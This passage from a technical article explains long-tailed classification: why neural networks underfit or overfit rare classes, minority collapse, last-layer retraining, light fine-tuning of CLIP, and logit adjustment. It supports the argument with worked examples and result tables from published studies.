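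This seems to help with rare classes in general. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc et al., 2026) bounds the time that idealised versions of several optimisers take to leave the region where every step favours the majority. As the minority shrinks, this time grows more slowly for the idealised versions of Adam and of Muon (a newer optimiser that normalises the update to each weight matrix as a whole) than for gradient descent. In the paper's experiments on text, tables and images, Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, both learned minority examples better than SGD. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that weighting each example's loss by 1/√π_y closed part of the gap between SGD and Adam, but adding such weights to Adam did not improve it.

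However, Adam doesn't remove the initial drop. In the study of 30 datasets, the networks were trained with Adam, and their accuracy on rare classes still fell to zero. The update formula suggests that this happens because Adam changes the size of the step for a rare class's weights, but the penalty on those weights is so much larger than the reward (27 times in the CIFAR-10-LT example) that the step still lowers the class's score.

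Unequal weight norms account for only part of the bias. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) reports that making all the weight vectors equally long did not equalise the average probabilities that a network assigned to the classes. Together with the similar balanced errors under SGD and Adam, this suggests that unequal norms are mostly a by-product of the bias under one optimiser rather than its cause.

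### Does the early bias last?

The early bias can persist even though large networks can often go on to fit every training example. The ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues trained on ImageNet-LT for 200 epochs still had a higher training error on tail classes than on head classes. The networks in the study of 30 datasets eventually fit nearly all of their training examples in both classes, but they still had lower test recall on the rare class.

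That paper attributes poor performance on rare classes to the order of learning, arguing that a network that learns the rare examples last only memorises them. The evidence for this is weak, since a network trained on only a handful of rare examples would be prone to overfitting in any order. Oversampling raised rare-class recall but left a large gap on the most imbalanced datasets, and it usually lowered recall on the common class.

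Francazi and colleagues' higher test recall is better evidence. They suggest that it comes partly from a different end point. Plain gradient descent can stop where the two classes' gradients cancel without being zero, and there the average gradient per example is still much larger for the rare class than for the common one. They also cite an argument by Ye and colleagues that the drop itself leads to overfitting. However, normalisation and oversampling act throughout training, and the runs had a fixed number of steps, so their advantage could come from the different end point or from a faster start. Neither would show that the drop does lasting harm.

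By contrast, in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's model, weighting each example by one over the square root of its class frequency made the network learn all the distinctions at about the same rate but did not change the final logits. This fits the common finding that reweighting helps if training stops early and does little if it continues to convergence. The model treats each training example's features as free variables, so it cannot predict how the network handles new images, which an early bias could still affect.

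None of these experiments corrects the bias only in the early phase and then continues with ordinary training, which would directly test whether the early bias does permanent damage. There is good evidence that it slows training, but much less that the damage lasts. The delay matters most when people compare settings using short runs, because a network tested during the drop may look much worse on rare classes than it would after full training.

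## Why rare classes overfit more

A network can fit its rare training images as well as its common ones and still fail on new images of the rare classes. Zhu and colleagues measured this on Places-LT, where a tail class has between 5 and 19 training images. They trained with a logit-adjusted loss, which counteracts the bias towards common classes by adding τ times the log of each class's prior to its logit. The table compares training and test recall for two values of τ.

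| | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recall, τ = 1.1 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
| Test recall, τ = 1.1 | 35.5% | 28.9% | 20.4% |
| Training recall, τ = 1.6 | 76.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Test recall, τ = 1.6 | 31.2% | 29.7% | 29.4% |

All three groups lose more than half of their recall between training and testing. With τ = 1.1, training recall is about the same for head and tail classes, but head classes lose 58% of it on new images and tail classes lose 75%. With τ = 1.6, recall is ten points higher on tail training images than on head training images, but still slightly lower on new tail images than on new head images. The network learned the tail training images, but most of what it learned applied only to them, so slow learning can't explain the drop on new tail images.

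Plain cross-entropy does worse on both counts. A ResNet-50 that Zhu and colleagues trained with it on ImageNet-LT correctly classified 66.0% of head-class test images but only 8.8% of tail-class ones. Its tail recall was nearly half as high on the test set as in training, so even in training it classified at most about a fifth of tail images correctly. Rare classes can therefore be underfit, overfit or both, depending on the loss and the network.

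### Training logits and test logits

The theory of Lyu and colleagues explains the overfitting in a simple setting, where a linear classifier has to separate two Gaussian clouds, as in the example with two classes in the plane, but in thousands of dimensions. This setting resembles training only the last layer of a network on fixed features.

With so many dimensions, the training data are usually separable, which means that a flat boundary can classify every training point correctly. Many boundaries do this, and Lyu and colleagues analyse the one with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. When logistic regression is trained on separable data, gradient descent gradually turns its boundary towards this one.

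The classifier's logit is f(x) = w·x + b, where w has length 1 and a positive logit means "rare". Lyu and colleagues proved what happens to this logit as the numbers of points and dimensions grow together:

- For new points, the logits of each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.
- For training points, the logits follow the same distribution, except that every value short of the margin moves up to the margin exactly.

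They simulated 10,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, with 15% of the points in the rare class and the class centres 3.5 standard deviations apart. The test logits formed two overlapping bell curves. The training logits formed the same curves, except that the overlap was cut off and its points were piled up at the two edges of the margin. More than half of the rare class's curve was in the part that was cut off. The figures in the table come from solving their equations for these settings.

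| | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit of new points | +0.67 | −1.86 |
| Logit that every training point reaches | +0.94 or more | −0.94 or less |
| Training points moved to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Training error | 0% | 0% |
| Error on new points | 25.2% | 3.1% |
| Error of the most accurate rule, given unlimited data | 10.5% | 1.2% |

The last row shows the effect of the priors alone, since even a perfect learner that maximizes overall accuracy would miss 10.5% of rare examples. Learning from limited data adds almost 15 percentage points to the error on the rare class and 2 to the error on the common one.

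Training logits can be so much better than test logits because each training point has its own random noise. In 4,000 dimensions, the noise in one point is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other, so the classifier can tilt w slightly towards one point's noise and raise that point's logit while hardly affecting the rest. Training does this for the thousands of points that would otherwise fall short of the margin. A new point has different noise, so the tilting doesn't raise its logit. The tilting also turns w away from the line that joins the two centres. In the simulation, the cosine of the angle between w and that line is about 0.72; with unlimited data it would be 1.

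### One budget for both classes

Let a point's push be the amount by which training improves its logit, compared with the logit that it would have as a new point. Lyu and colleagues showed that the average squared push over all the training points cannot exceed

(1 − c²) · d/n

where c is the cosine just mentioned, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training points. In the simulation this comes to about 0.19. The classifier uses the whole allowance, because that is how it gets the widest margin. Lyu and colleagues call the allowance an "overfitting budget", and the two classes share it.

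The budget counts every point equally, whatever its class. If the boundary moves slightly towards the rare class, the 1,500 rare points need more push and the 8,500 common points need less. Moving it further keeps reducing the budget used until the total push is the same in both classes. In the simulation, the total is about 830 in each class, or an average of 0.55 per rare point and 0.10 per common point. In general, with two classes, the average push on rare points is the average push on common points multiplied by the imbalance ratio.

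The rare class makes up 15% of the data but accounts for about 60% of the total distortion. Distorting the common class instead would require more distortion overall, because that class is nearly six times as large. The boundary ends up close to the rare class's centre, and about a quarter of the rare training points are on the correct side only because the distortion moved them there.

In the simulation, some of the avoidable error comes from the position of the boundary and some from the direction of w. The trained classifier has a balanced error of about 14%, compared with 4% given unlimited data. Moving the boundary to the midpoint, which a wider margin for the rare class would do without changing w, lowers the error to about 10%. This removes less than half of the avoidable error. Removing the rest would require a better w, which only more data or better features can provide.

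The budget shrinks as the number of examples n grows relative to the number of dimensions d. Beyond a threshold, the training data are no longer separable and the logits stop piling up at an edge. Training then distorts them less, and the distortion fades as n/d grows. This is one reason linear models with a handful of inputs and thousands of examples show little of the effect.

### Checks on cells, images and text

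Lyu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three real datasets. The first had 2,000 measurements of gene activity for each of 953 immune cells, 20% of which belonged to the rarer of two types of T cell. The second had 555 CIFAR-10 images of dogs and deer, 10% of them deer. A pretrained ResNet-18 had turned each image into 512 numbers. The third had 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them negative, each represented by 768 numbers from the language model BERT.

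In each case they trained only a linear classifier on these features. The training logits followed the truncated bell curves, and the truncation was more severe for the rare class. The pattern holds for data as different as cells and film reviews, which is encouraging because real features are not Gaussian. However, the datasets are small, and each has only two classes.

In a three-class simulation and a three-class model trained on 500, 223 and 100 CIFAR-10 images, Lyu and colleagues found that the training logits looked like a bell-shaped cloud cut off by two planes. They conjecture that something similar happens with any number of classes but haven't proved it. The theory also takes the features as given, whereas a deep network learns its features from the same imbalanced data.

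### When rare classes merge in the last layer

Papyan, Han and Donoho found in 2020 that if a network trains for long enough on balanced data, the feature vectors of each class shrink towards a single point. The points for different classes spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible, and each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with its point. This pattern is called neural collapse. With ten classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors is −1/9, an angle of about 96°.

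In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to this arrangement when some classes are rare. They replaced everything below the last layer with one freely adjustable feature vector per training example. They limited only the average squared length of the feature vectors and of the weight vectors. These limits stand in for weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training recipes include.

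Fang and colleagues then gave some classes many examples and the others few. As the imbalance ratio rose, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrank. Past a critical ratio the angles were zero, so all the rare classes had the same weight vector. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. In neural collapse, by contrast, classes end up as far apart as possible. A network with minority collapse gives all the rare classes equal probability on any image. It might still recognise that a photograph shows an animal from one of the rare classes, but not which one.

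The critical ratio is finite. Fang and colleagues found it numerically but proved only that the rare-class vectors merge as the ratio goes to infinity. Hong and Ling later derived the exact critical ratio.

The reward and penalty in the update formula help to explain why the weight vectors of rare classes merge. The penalty is nearly the same for every rare class because it comes mostly from the same images of common classes. Only the reward differs between rare classes, and it is weak because each has few images. The total length of the weight vectors is also limited, so using length to separate two rare classes leaves less for separating common ones, which contribute far more to the average loss.

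Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, tested the extreme case, in which some classes have no images. They trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after emptying 50 of its 100 classes but kept a weight vector for each empty class. These vectors started out nearly perpendicular to one another, but training pushed them in nearly the same direction, and within 50 epochs the average cosine between them was above 0.99.

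### How much imbalance it takes

Fang and colleagues tested whether this happens in real networks by training two standard convolutional architectures, VGG and ResNet, on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Each version kept three, five or seven of the ten classes at full size and made the rest rare. The rare classes' weight vectors merged once the imbalance ratio was large enough, and stronger weight decay lowered the ratio at which they merged.

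The ratios were extreme, however. With seven common classes, a ResNet-18 collapsed completely at a ratio of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves one or two images in each rare class. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely with ordinary weight decay on benchmarks like CIFAR-10-LT, with a ratio of 100. Partial collapse is more relevant to them, because the angles between rare classes shrink well before they reach zero.

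In another experiment, Fang and colleagues trained networks with five or six images in each rare class and made the common classes either equally small or 1,000 times as large. Accuracy on the rare classes was lower with the larger common classes. Part of this drop is the ordinary effect of the priors, because the test counts a rare image as wrong if the network assigns it to a common class. Fang and colleagues note that many of the errors were rare images assigned to common classes.

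Oversampling the rare images widened the angles between the weight vectors again, as the model predicted, since repeating an example in the model has the same effect as adding more examples. It also improved accuracy on new images. On FashionMNIST with five common and five rare classes, the best oversampling rate raised the share of rare test images that a VGG-11 network identified from 20.3% to 57.2%. The best rate was never 1,000, which would have fully equalised the classes. A thousand copies of the same six pictures can restore the angles, but they add no information about how other pictures of the class might look.

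A network in complete minority collapse underfits its rare classes. It cannot reach zero training error because it cannot tell training images from different rare classes apart. The truncated logits of Lyu and colleagues arise in the opposite case, where a flexible model fits every training point. Strong weight decay and extreme imbalance ratios favour collapse, while a large network with weak weight decay is more likely to memorise. The low training recall on the tail of ImageNet-LT looks more like collapse, although a network that needed more training on its rare images would give much the same result.

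### Restoring the symmetric arrangement

Li and colleagues proved that the distortion comes from averaging the loss over all examples at once. They instead averaged it within each class and then across classes, which weights each example by one over the size of its class. The minimum of this loss is ordinary neural collapse, however imbalanced the data, as long as every class has at least one example. Their proof fixes the length of all feature and weight vectors at 1, so classes can differ only in direction.

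ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer were trained on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT for 800 epochs, with no weight decay and imbalance ratios of up to 100. The features were close to the symmetric arrangement in every case. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, the average cosine between a class's features and another class's weight vector was −0.109, compared with a theoretical value of −0.111.

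They also compared the two kinds of averaging using a variant of cross-entropy that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. With the ordinary average, the cosines between classes rose from about −0.3 (107°) among the head classes to about 0.1 (84°) among the tail classes, so the tail classes had less room between them. With the class-by-class average, all the cosines were within 0.024 of one another.

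These measurements describe the training images, and the features of new images may not be arranged as neatly. The smallest classes of CIFAR-100-LT have five training images each. A network can map those five images to a single point, at exactly the ideal angle from the other 99 classes, by memorising them. In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, a quarter of new rare points were misclassified even though the training set was perfectly separated. Whether weights like these improve recall on new images depends on how closely the network fits its training data.

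### Is the last layer at fault, or the features?

If imbalance mainly damages the last layer, retraining only that layer should be enough. Kang and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as decoupled training. The first stage trains the whole network on the imbalanced data in the usual way. The second stage freezes the feature extractor and corrects the last layer, either by retraining it on batches with equal numbers of examples from each class or by dividing each weight vector by a power of its length. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling worked better in the first stage, because balanced sampling shows the network a less varied set of images.

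When Zhu and colleagues reran decoupled training on ImageNet-LT, retraining the last layer raised tail recall from 8.8% to 27.0%, and rescaling its weights instead raised it to 31.4%. Head recall fell from 66.0% to 61.9% and 60.2% respectively, but overall accuracy rose by about five points in both cases. The features must have contained a good deal of information about the tail classes that the original last layer did not use.

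Much of the later work changed the features and the last layer together, so it is hard to tell which change helped. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by testing many corrections on one set of frozen features. The tests used CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, and the features came from a network with carefully tuned regularisation. The table gives some of the results.

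| Last layer | All | Head | Medium | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.4% | 78.7% | 47.4% | 14.3% |
| Logit-adjusted loss (τ = 1) | 52.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 52.5% | 75.6% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
| Weights rescaled by their length | 53.0% | 74.7% | 47.3% | 34.3% |
| Class-balanced loss | 54.3% | 71.7% | 51.3% | 37.5% |

The best correction here more than doubles tail recall but still leaves tail classes 34 points behind head classes, and each gain for the tail lowers head recall somewhat. Overall, the methods are within about six points of one another. How the features are trained seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method. With the same logit-adjusted loss, Zhu and colleagues reached 45.6% when they trained a ResNet-32 from scratch on this dataset, nearly seven points below the 52.2% in the table. The two studies differ in more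 than the features, so this comparison is rough.

For each class, Lu and colleagues also divided the spread of the logits by the gap between the average logit of its members and that of all other images. A high value means that members and non-members are hard to tell apart. On the test images, the value rose steadily from head to tail classes. How well a class could be told apart from the rest stayed roughly the same across retraining methods, which Lu and colleagues attributed to the data and the features. Retraining the last layer mostly changes how the classes compete with each other and does little to separate a class such as lynx from the rest.

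They also argue that the length of the weight vectors, which researchers often use to diagnose bias, is unreliable because adding the same vector to every class's weights can change their lengths without changing the predictions.

Better features can help head and tail classes at once. Zhu and colleagues tested the logit-adjusted loss with and without ProCo, a contrastive method that trains the feature extractor to bring images of the same class closer together. On ImageNet-LT, adding ProCo raised tail recall from 29.4% to 37.2% and head recall from 62.1% to 66.4%. The last-layer corrections in the table above gain tail recall only by losing some head recall. The ProCo runs had a shorter training schedule, so longer training can't explain the gain.

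### Heavy and light fine-tuning

Pretrained models allow a sharper test because their features are learned before training on the imbalanced data begins. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) started from CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest.

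Shi and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet-LT and Places-LT by training only a new last layer, the whole image network, or a small part of it, each time with the logit-adjusted loss. To train a small part, they either picked a small share of the weights at random or added small trainable modules to the frozen network. The table shows recall on the test images.

| What they trained | ImageNet-LT head | ImageNet-LT tail | Places-LT head | Places-LT tail |
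|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 67.7% | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| Last layer only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Whole network | 82.2% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 36.2% |
| Small random share of weights | 80.9% | 72.2% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Small added modules | 81.3% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.9% |

Before fine-tuning, CLIP does about as well on the tail classes of ImageNet-LT as on the head classes, so the tail classes aren't inherently harder. They are rare in ImageNet-LT but not in the web images CLIP learned from. Fine-tuning the whole network lowers tail recall by 14 points on ImageNet-LT and 10 on Places-LT. CLIP starts with good features for the tail classes, and training on a few images of each makes those features worse.

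Light fine-tuning keeps nearly all of the improvement on head classes and also improves the tail. Which weights are trained hardly matters, since a random selection does almost as well as purpose-built modules. When Shi and colleagues varied the share of weights they trained, around 0.1% to 2% worked best, and larger shares did worse even after a search for the best learning rate.

They traced the damage to the features of the tail classes. Fine-tuning the whole network separates the classes well, making the features of different classes almost perpendicular. But it also changes the distances between images of the same tail class, and changes them differently for training and test images. Light fine-tuning separates the classes about as well without creating this mismatch.

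Logit adjustment assumes that P(x | y) is the same in training and in use. This still holds for the photographs, but the mismatch breaks it for their features, because the network has fitted itself to the training images. Shi and colleagues showed that the right correction for a class then needs an extra term, the log of the ratio between the density of its features in training and in testing. Nobody can estimate that ratio from a handful of images, so they recommend preventing the mismatch. The truncated logits of Lyu and colleagues are a similar mismatch in a single dimension.

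Even with good features, a classifier still needs to correct for the priors. When Shi and colleagues ran the light method on ImageNet-LT with plain cross-entropy, recall was 84.7% on head classes and 33.7% on tail classes. Switching to the logit-adjusted loss lowered head recall to 79.7% and raised tail recall to 61.7%. Starting the last layer from CLIP's text features for the class names, instead of random weights, raised tail recall by another ten points, because with so few images the name of a class was a better guide to its weight vector than the images alone.

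This depends on the pretrained features already containing the distinctions that the task needs. On iNaturalist 2018, CLIP without fine-tuning recognises broad groups such as kingdoms but does poorly on individual species. Shi and colleagues trained on this dataset for 20 epochs instead of 10 and tuned 4.75 million weights, compared with 0.62 million on ImageNet-LT and 0.18 million on Places-LT. The tuned weights were still less than 6% of the image network, and the model reached 81.1% recall on the tail species.

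## Logit adjustment

A network that has learned the class frequencies of its training data needs a correction to do well on every class. Logit adjustment shifts each class's logit by τ·log π_y, where π_y is the class's frequency in the training data and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. The shift can be applied to a trained network's scores or built into the training loss. Menon and colleagues derived both forms from the probability that each class would have if all classes were equally common.

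### The balanced posterior

Minimising balanced error is the same as minimising ordinary error in a world where each of the L classes has a prior of 1/L. If P(x | y) is the same in that world, Bayes' rule gives

P_bal(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) · (1/L)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class". The factor 1/L is also the same for every class, so the best prediction is the class under which the input is most likely, whatever the training priors were.

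Cross-entropy training instead gives an estimate of P(y | x), which is proportional to P(x | y)·π_y. Dividing by the prior leaves the balanced posterior:

P_bal(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / π_y

In a softmax classifier, the estimate of P(y | x) is proportional to e^{f_y(x)}. Dividing this estimate by the class prior π_y is the same as subtracting log π_y from the logit f_y(x), so the class with the highest balanced posterior is the one with the largest f_y(x) − log π_y.

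### Adjusting the scores after training

The post hoc form adds the strength τ and leaves the network as it is:

prediction = argmax_y [ f_y(x) − τ · log π_y ]

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the subtraction raises every logit, and raises those of rare classes most. For the photograph with logits of 2 for deer, 1 for fox and 0 for lynx, suppose the training photographs were 90% deer, 8% foxes and 2% lynx.

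| | Deer | Fox | Lynx | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (τ = 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Deer |
| Adjusted, τ = 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.26 | 1.96 | Fox |
| Adjusted, τ = 1 | 2.11 | 3.53 | 3.91 | Lynx |

The network gave the lynx a probability of 9%, which is 4.5 times the lynx's share of the data. It gave the deer 67%, which is less than the deer's share. The photograph is therefore evidence for a lynx and against a deer. After the full adjustment, the probabilities are 9% for deer, 37% for fox and 54% for lynx.

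Sanchez Aimar and colleagues interpret the strength τ as a choice of target class distribution, since adjusting by τ is the right correction when the class priors in use are proportional to π_y^{1−τ}. A τ between 0 and 1 suits a milder imbalance than the one in the training data, and τ = 2 suits a reversed long tail, where the rarest training class is the most common. If the class priors in use are known, one can correct for them without retraining by adding log(new prior / training prior) to each logit.

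Neural networks are often overconfident, with logits that lie too far apart, and a τ other than 1 can also correct for this. Dividing the adjusted score by τ doesn't change which class scores highest, so the rule is equivalent to picking the largest f_y(x)/τ − log π_y. If the logits are twice as far apart as they should be, τ = 2 halves the gaps and then applies the full correction. Menon and colleagues therefore treat τ as a setting to tune, though tuning it on only a few rare-class examples has its own problems.

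### Building the adjustment into the loss

The other form adds τ·log π_y to each logit inside the softmax during training:

loss = −log [ e^{f_y(x) + τ·log π_y} / Σ_{y′} e^{f_{y′}(x) + τ·log π_{y′}} ]

At test time, the network predicts the class with the largest f_y(x), with no adjustment.

Adding τ log π_y to the logits during training has the same effect as subtracting it after training. Let g_y(x) = f_y(x) + log π_y be the score inside the softmax when τ = 1. Cross-entropy training makes g_y(x) an estimate of the ordinary log-posterior, log P(y | x), up to a constant shared by all classes. The raw logit f_y(x) is then g_y(x) − log π_y, which is the post hoc formula.

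In the wildlife example, the training loss subtracts 3.9 from the lynx's logit before the softmax, but only 0.1 from the deer's. To fit the lynx photographs, the network has to learn raw lynx logits high enough to make up for the subtraction. At test time, the classifier uses these higher raw logits without subtracting anything. The post hoc form instead adds 3.9 directly to the lynx's logit after training.

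The adjusted loss also changes the start of training. Under ordinary cross-entropy, an untrained network whose raw logits are all zero gives every class the same probability. Under the adjusted loss with τ = 1, its softmax outputs equal the class priors from the first step, so it doesn't have to spend its first steps learning the class frequencies. If all images have the same feature vector, as assumed earlier, the reward and the penalty on a class's weights are then equal. For the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT, both are 49.8, compared with a reward of 45 and a penalty of 1,236 under ordinary cross-entropy.

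Using both the logit-adjusted loss and the post hoc adjustment at full strength corrects for class imbalance twice. The raw logits from a network trained with this loss already estimate the balanced posterior, so subtracting log π_y again leaves log P(y | x) − 2·log π_y. This is equivalent to τ = 2 and favours rare classes as strongly as the uncorrected network favoured common ones. In the ideal case the strengths add, so a loss with τ = 0.5 followed by a post hoc adjustment of 0.5 would make one full correction.

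Balanced sampling can cause the same mistake, because batches with equal numbers from each class no longer reflect the original priors. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, found that combining such batches with their adjusted loss could make results worse. They calculated that, near the end of training, the combination weights a class by one over the square of its size, when one over its size would be enough.

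Their loss, Balanced Softmax, is the case τ = 1. It multiplies each exponentiated logit by the number of training examples of its class:

p_y(x) = n_y · e^{f_y(x)} / Σ_{y′} n_{y′} · e^{f_{y′}(x)}

Multiplying the exponential of a logit by n_y is the same as adding log n_y to the logit. The term log n_y differs from log π_y only by the log of the total number of training examples, which cancels in the softmax fraction. Ren and colleagues derived the formula by using the same logits to describe the posteriors for both a balanced test set and the imbalanced training set.

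"Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition" also tries to derive the adjustment from a bound on the test error, which gives n_y^{1/4} in place of n_y, or τ = 0.25. In its experiments, an exponent of 1 worked best, and the paper concludes that the bound may not be tight. The argument from the priors therefore supports τ = 1 much better than the bound does.

### Margins between pairs of classes

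The adjusted loss can also be written in terms of the differences between logits:

loss = log [ 1 + Σ_{y′≠y} (π_{y′}/π_y)^τ · e^{f_{y′}(x) − f_y(x)} ]

With τ = 1, the loss gives each rival class y′ an advantage of log(π_{y′}/π_y) over the true class y. This pairwise margin is the extra lead the true class needs to get the same loss as under plain cross-entropy. For a photograph of a lynx, the margin against deer is log 45, or about 3.8. For a photograph of a deer, the margin against lynx is about −3.8, so the loss can be small even if the raw lynx logit is slightly higher.

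Earlier losses also used margins, but each margin depended on only the true class or only the rival class. Cao and colleagues made the margin proportional to π_y^{−1/4}, where y is the true class. Tan and colleagues reduced the influence of rare rivals. Menon and colleagues showed that neither loss is Fisher consistent for the balanced error. A loss is Fisher consistent for an error if the classifier that minimises the loss on unlimited data also minimises that error.

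Their consistency theorem covers a family of losses that combine weights and margins. Choose any positive number δ_y for each class. The loss

(δ_y/π_y) · log [ 1 + Σ_{y′≠y} (δ_{y′}/δ_y) · e^{f_{y′}(x) − f_y(x)} ]

is Fisher consistent for the balanced error. The proof takes three steps:

1. Without the weight in front, this is cross-entropy on the shifted logits f_y(x) + log δ_y. Its minimiser makes these equal to the log-posterior of the training data, so f_y(x) = log P(y | x) − log δ_y, up to a constant shared by all classes.
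2. Multiplying the loss of class y by δ_y/π_y has the same effect as changing the class priors in the training data by that factor. The posterior becomes proportional to P(y | x)·δ_y/π_y.
3. Putting this posterior into the first step gives f_y(x) = log P(y | x) + log δ_y − log π_y − log δ_y. The δ terms cancel, which leaves the log of the balanced posterior.

Setting δ_y = π_y removes the weight and gives the logit-adjusted loss with τ = 1. Setting δ_y = 1 removes the margins and gives ordinary cross-entropy weighted by 1/π_y. With unlimited data the two losses lead to the same predictions, but they behave very differently when a network can fit all its training data.

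For two classes, Menon and colleagues found that a combination of weights and margins is consistent exactly when the two together correct by the prior odds, which are 19 to 1 in the Gaussian example. Full weights alone correct by a factor of 19, and so do full margins, so using both corrects by a factor of 361 instead of 19.

*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves that the logit-adjusted loss is not consistent for the balanced error when τ differs from 1. Weighting each example by π_y^{τ−1} restores consistency, since this is the theorem's case δ_y = π_y^τ. At τ = 0.5, the weight is one over the square root of the class prior.

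### The Gaussian example, corrected

In the example with two classes in the plane, the log-odds of the rare class were 2.83t − 2.94, where t is the position along the line between the two centres. The post hoc adjustment adds 2.94τ. The boundary, where the log-odds are zero, moves from t = 1.04 to

t = 1.04 · (1 − τ)

The table gives the errors on 10,000 points, of which 500 are rare.

| τ | Boundary | Rare points missed | Common points mislabelled | Balanced error | Overall error |
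|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 177 | 67 | 18.1% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 93 | 252 | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 39 | 747 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 2 | −1.04 | 4 | 3,368 | 18.1% | 33.7% |

Half the correction (τ = 0.5) removes nearly three-quarters of the avoidable balanced error and raises the overall error by only one point. The second half lowers the balanced error by another 2.7 points but raises the overall error by another 4.5. At τ = 2, the balanced error is as high as it was without the correction, but the mistakes now fall on the common class, and the classifier mislabels a third of all points.

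Menon and colleagues tested this example by fitting a linear classifier to 10,000 sampled points and evaluating it on 10,000 more, repeating this 100 times. The logit-adjusted loss came close to the lowest possible balanced error, as did the post hoc form with a suitable τ, but the losses with margins from only one class did not.

### Dividing the scores instead of shifting them

Weight normalisation, which Kang and colleagues used in decoupled training, rescales each class's score to f_y(x)/‖w_y‖^τ, where τ is a separate setting from the τ in logit adjustment. It relies on common classes having longer weight vectors, which they don't have under Adam. Dividing by the class prior instead avoids this problem but leaves a more basic one.

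Dividing a score by a positive number can't change its sign. Suppose a photograph gets 2 for deer and −1 for lynx. After any such division, the deer's score is still positive and the lynx's still negative, so the classifier can't predict lynx. A divisor below 1 lowers the lynx's score further. Logit adjustment with τ = 1 instead gives 2.11 for deer and 2.91 for lynx, so the classifier predicts lynx.

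A softmax classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the sign of a single logit has no meaning. Suppose the deer scores 2 and the lynx −1. Dividing the deer's score by 2 and the lynx's by 1 gives 1 and −1, so the deer wins. Adding 5 to both original scores makes them 7 and 4 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the same division now gives 3.5 and 4, so the lynx wins. Weight normalisation can therefore make different predictions from the same probabilities and divisors, so it can't be consistent for the balanced error. In the Gaussian test, it made the classifier worse at every strength.

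### Older versions of the same correction

Correcting a classifier for its class priors is much older than deep learning. Menon and colleagues credit an earlier method, threshold moving, which changes the probability above which a two-class model predicts the rare class. Fawcett and Provost used it in 1996, and Zhou and Liu studied a version for several classes in 2006. To minimise the balanced error, the model should predict the rare class whenever its estimated probability exceeds that class's prior. In the Gaussian example, this lowers the threshold from 50% to 5%.

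Social scientists have used the correction to reduce data collection. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied wars between pairs of countries. Their data had 303,814 observations, one for each pair in each year, and only 1,042 of them were wars. They advised researchers to collect every war but only a small random sample of the peaceful cases, and then to correct the fitted model for the altered proportions, which is called prior correction. If someone kept 1,042 peaceful cases, for example, the model's odds of war would be about 291 times too high, and subtracting log 291, or about 5.7, from the log-odds would correct this. Here the correction adapts a model trained on balanced data to an imbalanced population, the reverse of the usual problem with long-tailed images.

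Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the version for any number of classes. They multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. They describe this formula as already well known.

The post hoc shift at τ = 1 therefore predates Menon and colleagues, who added the adjustable strength, the theorem on losses, and evidence that the correction works in deep networks trained on long-tailed images.

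### Results from 2021

Menon and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on the two CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on the others, using SGD with momentum. The table gives the balanced error averaged over five runs, with each method's strength in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.16% | 61.64% | 53.11% | 38.66% |
| Weight normalisation (1) | 24.02% | 58.89% | 52.00% | 48.05% |
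| Weight normalisation (best) | 21.50% | 58.76% | 49.37% | 34.10% |
| Post hoc adjustment (1) | 22.60% | 58.24% | 49.66% | 33.98% |
| Post hoc adjustment (best) | 19.08% | 57.90% | 49.56% | 33.80% |
| Logit-adjusted loss (1) | 22.33% | 56.11% | 48.89% | 33.64% |

The rows marked "best" use the strength that gave the lowest error. That value would not be known in advance, so these figures show the most that tuning could achieve. Tuning cut the error of the post hoc form by another 3.5 points on CIFAR-10-LT, but by only 0.1 on ImageNet-LT.

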